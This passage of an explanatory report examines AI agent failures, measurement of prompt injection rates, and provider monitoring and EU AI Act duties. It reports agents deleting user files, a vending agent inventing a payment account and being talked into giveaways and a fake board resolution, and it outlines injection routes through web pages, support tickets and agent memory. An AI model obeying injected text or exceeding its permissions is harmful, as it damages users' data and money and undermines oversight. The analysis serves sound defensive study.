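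The exact percentages are not very reliable, because respondents reported what they believed about their own systems and nobody checked. The answers also vary greatly with the question. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* reports that only 23% of respondents claimed full visibility into the agents they run, in a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders for Rubrik, another security vendor. The word "full" may explain much of the difference from 84%. The surveys may well understate the problem, since managers can't report a lack of visibility into agents they have never heard of.

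A company that can audit every action its agent takes may still not know beforehand which actions the agent can take. Perfect logs would let the company see exactly how its agent deleted a database, but only after the deletion.

### Why incidents don't give failure rates

it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that in July 2026 users said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and one developer said it had wiped a production database. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, described the most common cause in a post reproduced in Willison (2026). In these cases, the user had given Codex full access and was running it without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to make a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that records where a user's own files are, and then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting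 user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considers this extremely rare but says it shouldn't happen even without those protections.

OpenAI had warned in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended, although the absolute rates were low. By Sottiaux's account, the deletions do not confirm that warning, because the model made a mistake while doing something ordinary rather than deliberately exceeding its instructions.

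OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of deletions. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times people had run the model with full access and no sandbox. Ten deletions would be one in a thousand if there were 10,000 such sessions, but one in a million if there were ten million. Readers of the news can't count those sessions, though OpenAI may be able to.

The number of deletions is uncertain too. Someone who recovers a file in five minutes has little reason to post about it, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet. The Kiro outage became widely known only in February 2026, after employees talked to a newspaper. The employees said it was at least the second recent disruption involving Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Retellings can also make an incident sound bigger. Gardhouse and Oueslati call the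 Kiro incident a regional outage, although Amazon says it affected one service in one region.

A later dispute at Amazon shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as an AI incident. According to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarises, internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

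Even a complete and undisputed list of incidents would not give a model's error rate. If GPT-5.6 makes the same mistake with the HOME setting inside a sandbox, the user's real files survive and nobody reports it. Reported incidents therefore come mostly from deployments with weak protections. A model that people often run with full access could have more reported incidents than one that makes the mistake twice as often but usually runs in a sandbox.

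## Users, attackers and other agents

Nobody had tried to trick GPT-5.6 when it deleted people's home folders. Other failures happen because a customer pushes the agent for a discount, or because a stranger plants text where the agent will read it. A model provider can imitate such people in a test, but it doesn't know who will interact with a particular shop's agent or how hard they will try to manipulate it.

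### Project Vend in the office and the newsroom

Anthropic's vending machine experiment tested similar agents with different customers. In the first phase, which *Project Vend* described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

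Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It was also easily persuaded, giving discount codes to people who asked and giving some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was an employee. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help with harmful substances.

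For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025), the agent also got a customer database and a web browser, and could always see what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation, and some of its staff could still fool the agent.

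The Wall Street Journal's newsroom got its own vending machine in mid-November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that journalists there persuaded the agent, Claudius, to set every price to zero. They also faked a board resolution, which both Claudius and a second agent acting as its manager accepted. The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000, while the Journal's headline gives the figure as "hundreds of dollars", so the two may measure different things. Wilkins writes in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the team in charge stopped the trial after three weeks.

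| | First office shop | Second phase | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | Sonnet 3.7, few tools | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, more tools | Set-ups from both phases |
| Customers | Anthropic staff | Anthropic staff | Journal reporters |
| Length | About a month | Several months | Three weeks |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks | Lost over $1,000 |

### Why the newsroom lost money

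The reporters had a story to write and good reason to see what they could get away with, but Anthropic's staff had also tried to break the agent from the beginning. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people at the AI labs and technology companies hosting its agents usually tried to fool each one several times a day. The reporters may have been more eager to try, because Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of asking for deals by the later part of the second phase. Anthropic says this contributed to the improved results in its office.

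The software also differed. Anthropic let the reporters test the set-ups from both phases, so the older one may have caused part of the loss. In its own offices, Anthropic kept changing the agent throughout the second phase and corrected problems as they appeared. The newsroom's three weeks might be better compared with the first month in San Francisco, when the agent also lost money.

The number of simultaneous requests could also have mattered. The Decoder mentions the model's context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, as a possible reason the agent failed to follow its own rules. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune in June 2026 that an agent with a single task is "really good", but gets a bit overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. Anthropic could test in a laboratory how an agent handles many parallel requests, without knowing anything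 about newsrooms.

In Project Vend, the customers, the software and the length of the trial all changed together, and there was only one newsroom, so nobody can say how much of the loss each difference caused. A controlled experiment would run the same version of the agent in several offices and newsrooms, with equal budgets and for equal periods.

A similar failure had occurred earlier, in the second phase, when Claudius held an office vote on a name for its new manager agent. One employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive of the business, and the project's overseers had to take back control. The false claim about the vote and the fake board resolution exploited much the same weakness. Anthropic could find that weakness in its own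 office, but it couldn't learn there how often people elsewhere would exploit it or how much they would take.

### Prompt injection

The reporters spoke to the agent directly, but a prompt injection can reach it through a web page, an email or a document that it reads during a legitimate task. The attack works because a model receives its system prompt, the user's request and the material it reads all as text, and has to judge which parts to obey. A person reading a supplier's invoice knows that a sentence in it can't change company policy. A model usually recognizes this too, but it sometimes follows such a sentence as an instruction.

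The refund agent's exposure to attack depends on who can write to the sources it reads. It is fairly well protected if it reads only order records from the shop's own database, but if it also reads customers' emails, anyone with an email account can send it text. The agent's permissions determine what a successful attacker can do.

Success rates in companies' injection tests vary enormously, even for a single model. VentureBeat reports these figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

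| Where the agent worked | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | Not needed |
| Graphical desktop, with extended reasoning | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Graphical desktop, with extended reasoning | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

After 200 attempts without safeguards, the same model had an attack success rate of 0% in the coding environment and 78.6% when operating a desktop. If Anthropic had to publish a single number, it could report the average, 39.3%, which would be badly wrong for both kinds of customer. Weighting by customers wouldn't help much. If 95% of them used the coding environment, the average would be 3.9%, which would understate the rate for desktop customers by a factor of twenty.

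VentureBeat describes this as moving the same attack from one environment to another. That is probably imprecise, because Anthropic says it used adaptive attackers, which change their approach in response to the target. The comparison therefore shows how an agent fares against an attacker suited to each setting, which is what a deployer would want to know.

### Attempts, safeguards and units

The desktop figures also show why the success rate of many attempts can't be calculated from the success rate of one. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would reach 78.6% after about eight tries. It took 200, so some scenarios must have been far harder than others, and attacks still failed in about a fifth of them. The test may also have been small. Success in 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios would give the reported 78.6% and 57.1%, and if there were only 14, the benefit of the safeguards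 is rather uncertain.

The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the deployment. A customer may be able to send the refund agent 200 messages, unless the shop blocks people after five. Someone who plants text on a public web page needs only one attempt per agent, and many agents may read it. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, an attack on 10,000 agents would succeed against about 20 of them on average. Those successes might be clustered, because copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy is more likely to work on the next.

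After 15 attempts, the rate for Opus 5 rose to 2.0%. On the same 1,130 attacks, which covered 28 scenarios, Opus 4.8 reached 5.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the model, which is the provider's responsibility. In December 2026, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported a wider range on Gray Swan's new public tracker, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL across 15 attacks. A shop that switched from the Nvidia model to the Google model would probably gain more than it would from most changes to its system prompt.

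A model's ranking can depend on the test. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but the model scored between two older models on the card's coding and computer-use safety tests.

Safeguards in the harness also change the results. In tests of a browser agent, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added protection, and in none of 129 scenarios with Anthropic's software scanning what the model read and checking risky actions before they ran. The true rate with that software could still be as high as about 2.3% of such scenarios (at 95% confidence, if the scenarios are independent). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the claim of near-immunity concerns Anthropic's own software. A system provider that builds its own harness around Opus 5 can't assume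 the same protection.

In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and measured the share of all attacks that worked. For Opus 4.5, this was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards Anthropic first released, and 1.4% with improved ones. The 1.4% is not directly comparable to the 57.1%, which is how often an attacker got through at least once in 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of working, an attacker would get through at least once in 100 attempts about three times in four. The real figure was probably lower, since attempts are not independent.

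Companies also differ in how many injection test results they publish. In a comparison from mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four surfaces: general tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. For one benchmark, ART, which came from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, from known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside accounts. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. The comparison does not list email as a separate surface, so a shop whose agent mainly answers email would have to guess which published test most resembles its own case.

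### Attacks in live use

Tests show what an attacker could achieve, but not what attackers are actually doing. Microsoft (2026) published some live evidence in November, in a summary of its annual Digital Defense Report. Four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on Azure, its cloud service:

| Technique | Share of observed attack activity |
|---|---|
| Malicious link injection | 52% |
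| Jailbreaks | 16% |
| Tool and agent abuse | 12% |
| Identity and credential abuse | 10% |

Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Judging by their names, link injection and tool abuse overlap with what injection tests measure. Credential abuse doesn't require fooling the model, because the attacker can use a stolen password to get into an agent's account. That risk would remain even if the model scored perfectly on injection tests, and only the companies that issue and guard the passwords can reduce it.

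These figures are shares of attacks, such as 52% for link injection, so they don't show how many attacks Microsoft saw or how many succeeded. Some of the alerts that Microsoft documents for Azure go off when somebody sends an AI application a link to a fraudulent site, or when a request comes from software associated with attackers. Such an alert shows an attempt, but not whether the agent followed the link, had access to anything valuable, or paid out any money. The figures also exclude attacks on agents that run outside Azure.

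Telemetry also misses attacks that nobody detects. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* (2026) quotes the company as saying that small changes in phrasing can manipulate an AI system and leave "little or no obvious trace". In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a page on what looks like a trusted news site. Hidden text on the page distorts the summary, and the analyst has no reason to suspect it. Security software can check links against a list of known fraudulent sites, but it has no such list for misleading sentences. Links may therefore top the table partly because they are easier to detect.

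Netskope, which sells software that monitors companies' use of online services, counted 129 injection and jailbreak attempts in every 10,000 AI alerts, according to Express Computer's *Downstream AI data violations more than double*. Of every 10,000 alerts, 8,752 were for a user or agent sending sensitive information to an AI application. These figures give a very different impression from Microsoft's but don't contradict them, because Netskope counted breaches of company policy as well as attacks. A provider could not work out from either set how many attacks a typical agent faces.

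Microsoft's own testers describe an attack that the live counts leave out, in which someone gets text into the notes that some agents keep between tasks and so influences their later work. The testers found that email was the main way to get text into those notes. They also saw people ignore requests for approval, which weakens the common argument that a human check will catch whatever the model misses. The shop that runs the refund agent could find out whether its staff read such requests, but the model provider could not.

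### When two companies' agents meet

An agent can also receive bad information from another agent that nobody has attacked. Suppose the shop's refund agent pays for a missing parcel once the courier's agent confirms the loss. The courier's agent, which another company built, assumes the shop has checked any customer's claim it passes on, so it confirms the loss if the parcel is worth less than £50.

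Both rules are sensible. The shop relies on the courier because the courier handled the parcel, and the courier saves the cost of investigating small claims. But when a customer falsely says that a £40 kettle never arrived, the shop's agent passes on the claim, the courier's agent confirms the loss, and the shop's agent pays without anyone having checked whether the kettle arrived. A test of either agent with a careful partner would find no fault. To predict the problem, someone would need to read both rules, and each company has only its own.

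An attacker can exploit the same trust. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) summarises a Cisco report describing a hypothetical attack in which a compromised research agent could insert hidden instructions into its findings, leading a financial agent to make unintended trades. One agent's failure can also spread to another without an attacker, as the inherited goal drift in the share-trading tests showed.

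### A shopkeeper and its manager

Project Vend's second phase included a trial of two agents working together, although one company ran both. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, to press it to perform better and stop it from giving so much away. The manager could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel set up for the two agents. The manager's rules looked strict, since it had to approve all financial decisions and nothing could sell at a margin below 50%.

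Under this arrangement, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $3 drink costs the shop as much as four 25% discounts, so anyone who tracked only discounts would have overestimated the arrangement's success. The manager refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started making money in spite of its manager.

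The two agents also distracted each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night, with messages that drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Claudius and its manager were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

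Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so the manager tended to approve what Claudius wanted to do. A third agent, which designed and sold clothing, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its clearly separate job let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The trial shows that a second agent can appear to add a check while mostly repeating the first one's judgement. Some of the fall in discounts may have had other causes, because the trial had no comparison shop without a manager and Anthropic changed other things at about the same time. Claudius had also been too generous from the start, so the problem did not arise only from combining the two agents.

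Agents from different companies could easily have the same problem, because most of the products in the AI Agent Index ran on one of three families of models. A shop might assume that a courier's agent gives it an independent opinion when the shop's own agent uses the same Claude model. The shop would have to ask the courier which model its agent uses, and the answer could change with the next update.

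Anthropic could diagnose the trouble with Seymour Cash because it had every message the two agents exchanged, and it could rewrite the instructions of both. It eventually stopped the all-night conversations with firmer prompts. The shop and the courier would each have only their own agent's instructions and their own record of the refund, and neither could change the other's agent. If they used models from different providers, each provider could test its own model thoroughly without ever running it with the other.

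## What providers can learn after release

A model provider that can't test the shop's agent together with the courier's could still observe how they work together after release. This is probably the best reply to the argument that providers assess models too early. A provider doesn't need to know every deployment in advance if it can see what goes wrong and correct its risk estimate within a few weeks. But the provider's records often don't show what went wrong.

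### Who records what

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer £40 for a cracked kettle. The agent is a software firm's product, and the firm's harness sends its requests directly to the model provider. If all four companies keep full records, they have roughly the following:

| Company | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that goes into the model, and the model's request for a £40 refund | Whether the shop would have approved the refund |
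| Software firm that runs the harness | The whole session, including each tool call, its result and any approval by staff | Whether the customer told the truth |
| Payment company | A valid refund request from the shop's account, and the payment | The customer's message, and whether a person or an agent made the request |
| Shop | The order, the customer's history, later complaints, and the kettle if it comes back | Why the model decided to pay, unless the software firm shares the session |

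*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information to monitor after release: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the finished application, and what impacts and incidents follow. In the refund example, the model provider has part of the first kind, the software firm most of the second, and the shop most of the third.

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid describes a case in which this division hides an attack. A coding agent reads a support ticket that contains malicious instructions, then uses a developer's access token to upload a change to GitHub. The harness receives the instruction, the tool server receives a token, and GitHub receives what looks like a developer uploading code. The article adds that AI labs can't tell whether an agent that deletes files from Google Drive is doing harm or routine work, because they don't know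 the business reason for the deletion.

Even a complete log may not show whether an action was right. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agent logs come from software that developers add around an agent, and they cover its intermediate decisions, tool calls and states. The log of the kettle refund might contain the line "refund, order 1187, £40, succeeded". That line would be the same if the kettle was cracked, the customer lied, the order was too old for a refund, or a manager made an exception over the phone.

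The model provider could see from the conversation that the customer claimed to have a manager's approval, but not whether the manager gave it. The shop would discover a lie about the damage if the kettle came back intact. But many shops wouldn't ask for a broken £40 kettle back, and then nobody would check whether it was damaged.

### What Anthropic learned from conversations

Providers have far more conversations than their staff could read, and reading them raises privacy problems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built in which Claude summarises each conversation without its private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups that come from too few accounts or whose descriptions still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, it recovered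 the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Anthropic ran its Clio system on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. It also used Clio to look for abuse, and found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they were a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. By using Clio to study real use, Anthropic also found mistakes in its filters that it could then correct. The filters flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

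Clio is much less useful for learning about the shop. Its published results leave out business customers, including everyone who uses the API. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio will miss rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They add that it covers what people say to Claude, not what happens afterwards.

Clio's results also can't reveal a single small firm with an unusually dangerous set-up, because its privacy rules treat information that could identify a 15-person business as private. Clio would therefore leave out a firm like the one in the earlier example, which caused most of the losses by paying its suppliers with hardly any checks. Anthropic's safety staff can run Clio without these protections and trace the results to individual accounts. These runs include some API traffic, but not traffic from organisations with zero-retention agreements.

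### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied agents using two sources of data. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the public API. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, using the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. The other source was Claude Code, where Anthropic runs the harness and can follow a session from start to finish.

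Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API calls, while customer service, finance and e-commerce each accounted for at most a few per cent. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

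Anthropic learned from Claude Code data how people's oversight of an agent changes with experience, which it could hardly have learned from tests before release. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

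Anthropic knew much less about the API agents. It can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it had to judge each tool call separately. It couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. It also couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and many of the riskiest calls looked like security evaluations.

The figures for human involvement could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic treats them as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But Anthropic also acknowledges that a customer's staff may review an action later, when Anthropic can't see the review. If the shop's staff check every refund at the end of the day before any money leaves, the agent could appear entirely unsupervised.

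The 0.8% is also easy to misread, because the sample counts calls, not agents. If a coding agent makes 198 file edits and a customer-service agent looks up one order and emails the customer, the email is the only irreversible call out of 200, or 0.5%, but one of the two agents can do something irreversible. Anthropic notes that agents that make many calls are overrepresented in the sample.

### Studies of other companies' agents

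OpenAI's closest equivalent replayed ChatGPT conversations and its own employees' coding-agent sessions, and also left out other companies' agents. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but these again came from Claude Code. The two labs have published most about their own products and little about agents that other companies build.

Some evidence about Microsoft's agents comes from public activity on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents there. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounted for 98.8% of the runs, but 56.4% of sessions used a Claude model and 17.5% used a GPT model. Another 25.3% had no record of the model, so someone who found a fault in one of those sessions wouldn't know which provider to tell.

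Providers can also study agents' tools instead of their conversations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of usage to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because editing a file changes something but is usually easy to undo. Stein's method doesn't require access to customers' prompts, but it covers only public tools, so it would miss an order lookup tool that the shop had written for itself.

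### Agreements and arrangements that block the view

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a customer's request. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters for these customers. But a filter that judges each request alone can miss a pattern that is only visible across several interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that continues to act after someone has told it to stop.

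Anthropic tried to solve this problem in June 2026 by requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that by September it was backing away from the requirement after businesses objected. The replacement, which Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers, lets a business keep the logs in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan these logs for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks, and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find people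 to deal with the alerts.

The default retention period for the Fable models is still 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, though eligible customers can use zero retention until the new system is ready. With OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but none of the content.

Both systems should help to catch misuse, but the provider wouldn't learn from either that the refund agent had paid the wrong customer, because a mistake isn't misuse and the provider's staff wouldn't see the conversation.

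Model providers may find it even harder to observe customers who rent a model through a cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service runs a copy of the provider's software in accounts the provider can't enter. AWS's *Data protection* states that providers therefore have no access to logs, prompts or responses.

In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported an exception: customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now does the human review that Anthropic requires and shares no content with Anthropic, even for Fable 5.2. Google Cloud still tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. Anthropic could therefore see what a refund agent does when it runs on Fable 5 through Google Cloud, but not when the same agent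 uses the same model through Amazon.

A provider sees no traffic from a model that others run from downloaded weights. Developers can embed a hidden pattern in the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as a way to identify a model after something has gone wrong. If an agent issued a mistaken refund, the pattern could show which model it used, but not what instructions or permissions the agent had.

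### What practitioners told NIST

NIST held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Its report, by Rao and colleagues, gives the fullest account of why information doesn't move between companies. Participants included model developers, deployers, outside evaluators and federal staff. The total was "over 250" according to the report, but its attendance figures add up to 216.

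Participants used the phrase "information asymmetry in monitoring". According to research that Rao and colleagues quote, developers don't know how people use their model unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. A participant complained of the reverse problem, that they couldn't see what outside suppliers' applications do with an organisation's data. Some organisations can't see all of their own use either, because employees use AI services on personal accounts.

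Companies that want to share information may not know where to send it. One participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing incident databases each have their own criteria, and participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. They also asked what a deployer should report to its suppliers and what the suppliers should report back.

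The workshops collected opinions, and Rao and colleagues don't estimate how common each problem is. The workshops also took place before the 2026 arguments over retention, which suggest that the participants were right about the main obstacles, particularly privacy.

Privacy law can prevent a willing company from sharing its logs. Pratt and Tanjaya, in a paper that Rao and colleagues quote, note that activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. For example, a customer who complains to a shop about a cracked kettle might mention a burn, and probably expects only the shop to read about it. Regulated businesses told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so having a careful reviewer at Anthropic would not resolve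 their concern.

Trade secrets are a separate problem, because a log with every customer's name removed can still reveal how a business works. The shop doesn't want fraudsters to know which refunds it pays without checking. Much of what the software firm sells is its system prompt and the design of its tools, and the model provider may be a competitor. Cognition, which sells coding agents and so competes with Claude Code, welcomed the plan to leave logs with customers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition also discourages providers from publishing usage data, since rivals could use it to learn about a provider's customers.

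Cost limits automated analysis less than it limits human review. A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so at that price ten million would cost about $4,900. Analysing long agent sessions would cost more, but a large provider could probably still afford it. If the software flagged one in a thousand of those ten million conversations and a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the review would take more than 800 hours. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to hire qualified people for this work, and that developers have little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them.

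Finally, a company may prefer not to know about faults, or not to have them in writing. If a shop reports 50 mistaken refunds to its provider, a customer's lawyer could use the report, and the provider can hardly claim that it was unaware of the fault. Participants at the workshops mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents, and the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed cites "legal exposure" as a reason for withholding data. This is evidence that companies fear legal consequences, but it doesn't show how often that fear stops them from reporting. Laws that require reports of serious incidents may outweigh the fear.

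### Should providers see more?

More access would help most against deliberate misuse. Someone using the shop's stolen credentials might send requests that each look normal, and only a comparison across weeks or accounts would reveal the theft. The provider is well placed to make that comparison because it can learn from attacks on all its customers.

But full access would give three companies records from a large share of the businesses that use agents, because most leading agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A break-in at any one of these companies could expose data from thousands of firms. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, but that wouldn't reduce the damage from a leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also warns that overly broad monitoring could enable surveillance of legitimate activity.

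Customers also had practical reasons to object. When Amazon began to require data sharing for Fable 5, the security research firm Securosis argued that the requirement had destroyed the main reason to use Bedrock, which was that model providers never saw a customer's data. A business that can't accept a provider's monitoring might choose an older model, or download one that nobody outside the business can monitor. A strict retention rule could therefore leave the provider with less information than a mild one.

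Leaving the logs with the customer looks like a reasonable compromise for catching misuse. It works well when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, but less well when the business itself is misusing the model, because the alert then goes to the people responsible. Providers can limit that risk by choosing carefully which customers qualify for zero retention, which both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict to eligible organisations.

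Reading customers' logs is much harder to justify when the aim is to estimate how often agents make ordinary mistakes. A provider could read every conversation the refund agent had last month and still not know which refunds were wrong. The shop could tell it more by reporting how many refunds it later found to be mistaken, without revealing anyone's name or address. However, someone at the shop would have to count them, and the count would still miss refunds to customers who lied about items the shop never asked to see.

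## How law and contracts divide responsibility

The EU's AI Act does not require the shop to count its agent's mistaken refunds or report them to anyone. It will require much more of an employer whose agent ranks job applicants, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems intended for use in eight sensitive areas, one of which covers recruitment. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets out which rules apply to common types of agent. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejections is subject to the full set of high-risk duties. One that processes refunds is mainly subject to transparency rules and data protection law, unless it also feeds into credit or insurance decisions.

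The Act also treats a model and the agent built on it as separate, each with its own provider. If a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a model it rents and sells the agent to employers, the model provider is responsible for the model, the firm is responsible for the agent, and each employer has duties as a deployer.

### What each company must tell the next

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires the model provider to give documentation to any company that intends to build the model into an AI system. Subject to the protection of trade secrets, the documentation must let that company understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own duties under the Act. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and size, how it can interact with outside software, and information about its training and testing data.

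That list does not include test results or known failure modes. The software firm could argue that nobody has a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without them. Article 53 requires the provider to record its evaluation results, but in a separate file that the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive on request. A regulator may therefore see results that the software firm never gets, although the largest model providers publish many of theirs in system cards. Providers of open-source models with public weights do not have to produce either document unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

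The software firm may get more from a contract. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 25* requires the firm to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, so if the recruitment agent books interviews through an open-source calendar connector, nobody has to tell the software firm whether the connector can also delete appointments.

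The software firm must in turn give the employer instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, these must state the accuracy the software firm measured, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, uses that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and how staff should oversee the agent. This duty falls on the software firm, not the model provider, and is the closest the Act comes to requiring a conditional estimate, such as a refund error rate that holds only "with clean order records".

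The employer must assign competent people to oversee the agent, make sure that any data under its own control is suitable, and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces a paragraph that also requires the employer to tell applicants it is using the system. If the employer has reason to think that the agent poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the agent and inform the authorities and either the software firm or the distributor. It must immediately tell the software firm about any serious incident.

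The duty to share information about ordinary performance is weaker. *Article 72* requires the software firm to collect data on the agent throughout its lifetime, including data that "may be provided by deployers". The employer has to pass on, "where relevant", what it learns from monitoring. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page adds that monitoring should, where relevant, cover how a system interacts with other AI systems and software. That would include problems like the one between the shop's agent and the courier's, if either agent were high-risk.

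For the recruitment agent, the duties look like this:

| From | To | What they must pass on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Software firm | Documentation of the model (Article 53) | Already applies |
| Supplier of a model or tool | Software firm | Whatever their written agreement specifies (Article 25) | December 2027 |
| Software firm | Employer | Instructions for use (Article 13) | December 2027 |
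| Employer | Software firm | Risks, serious incidents and relevant monitoring results (Article 26) | December 2027 |
| Software firm or employer | Model provider | Nothing under these articles | |

### Reports that stop at the software firm

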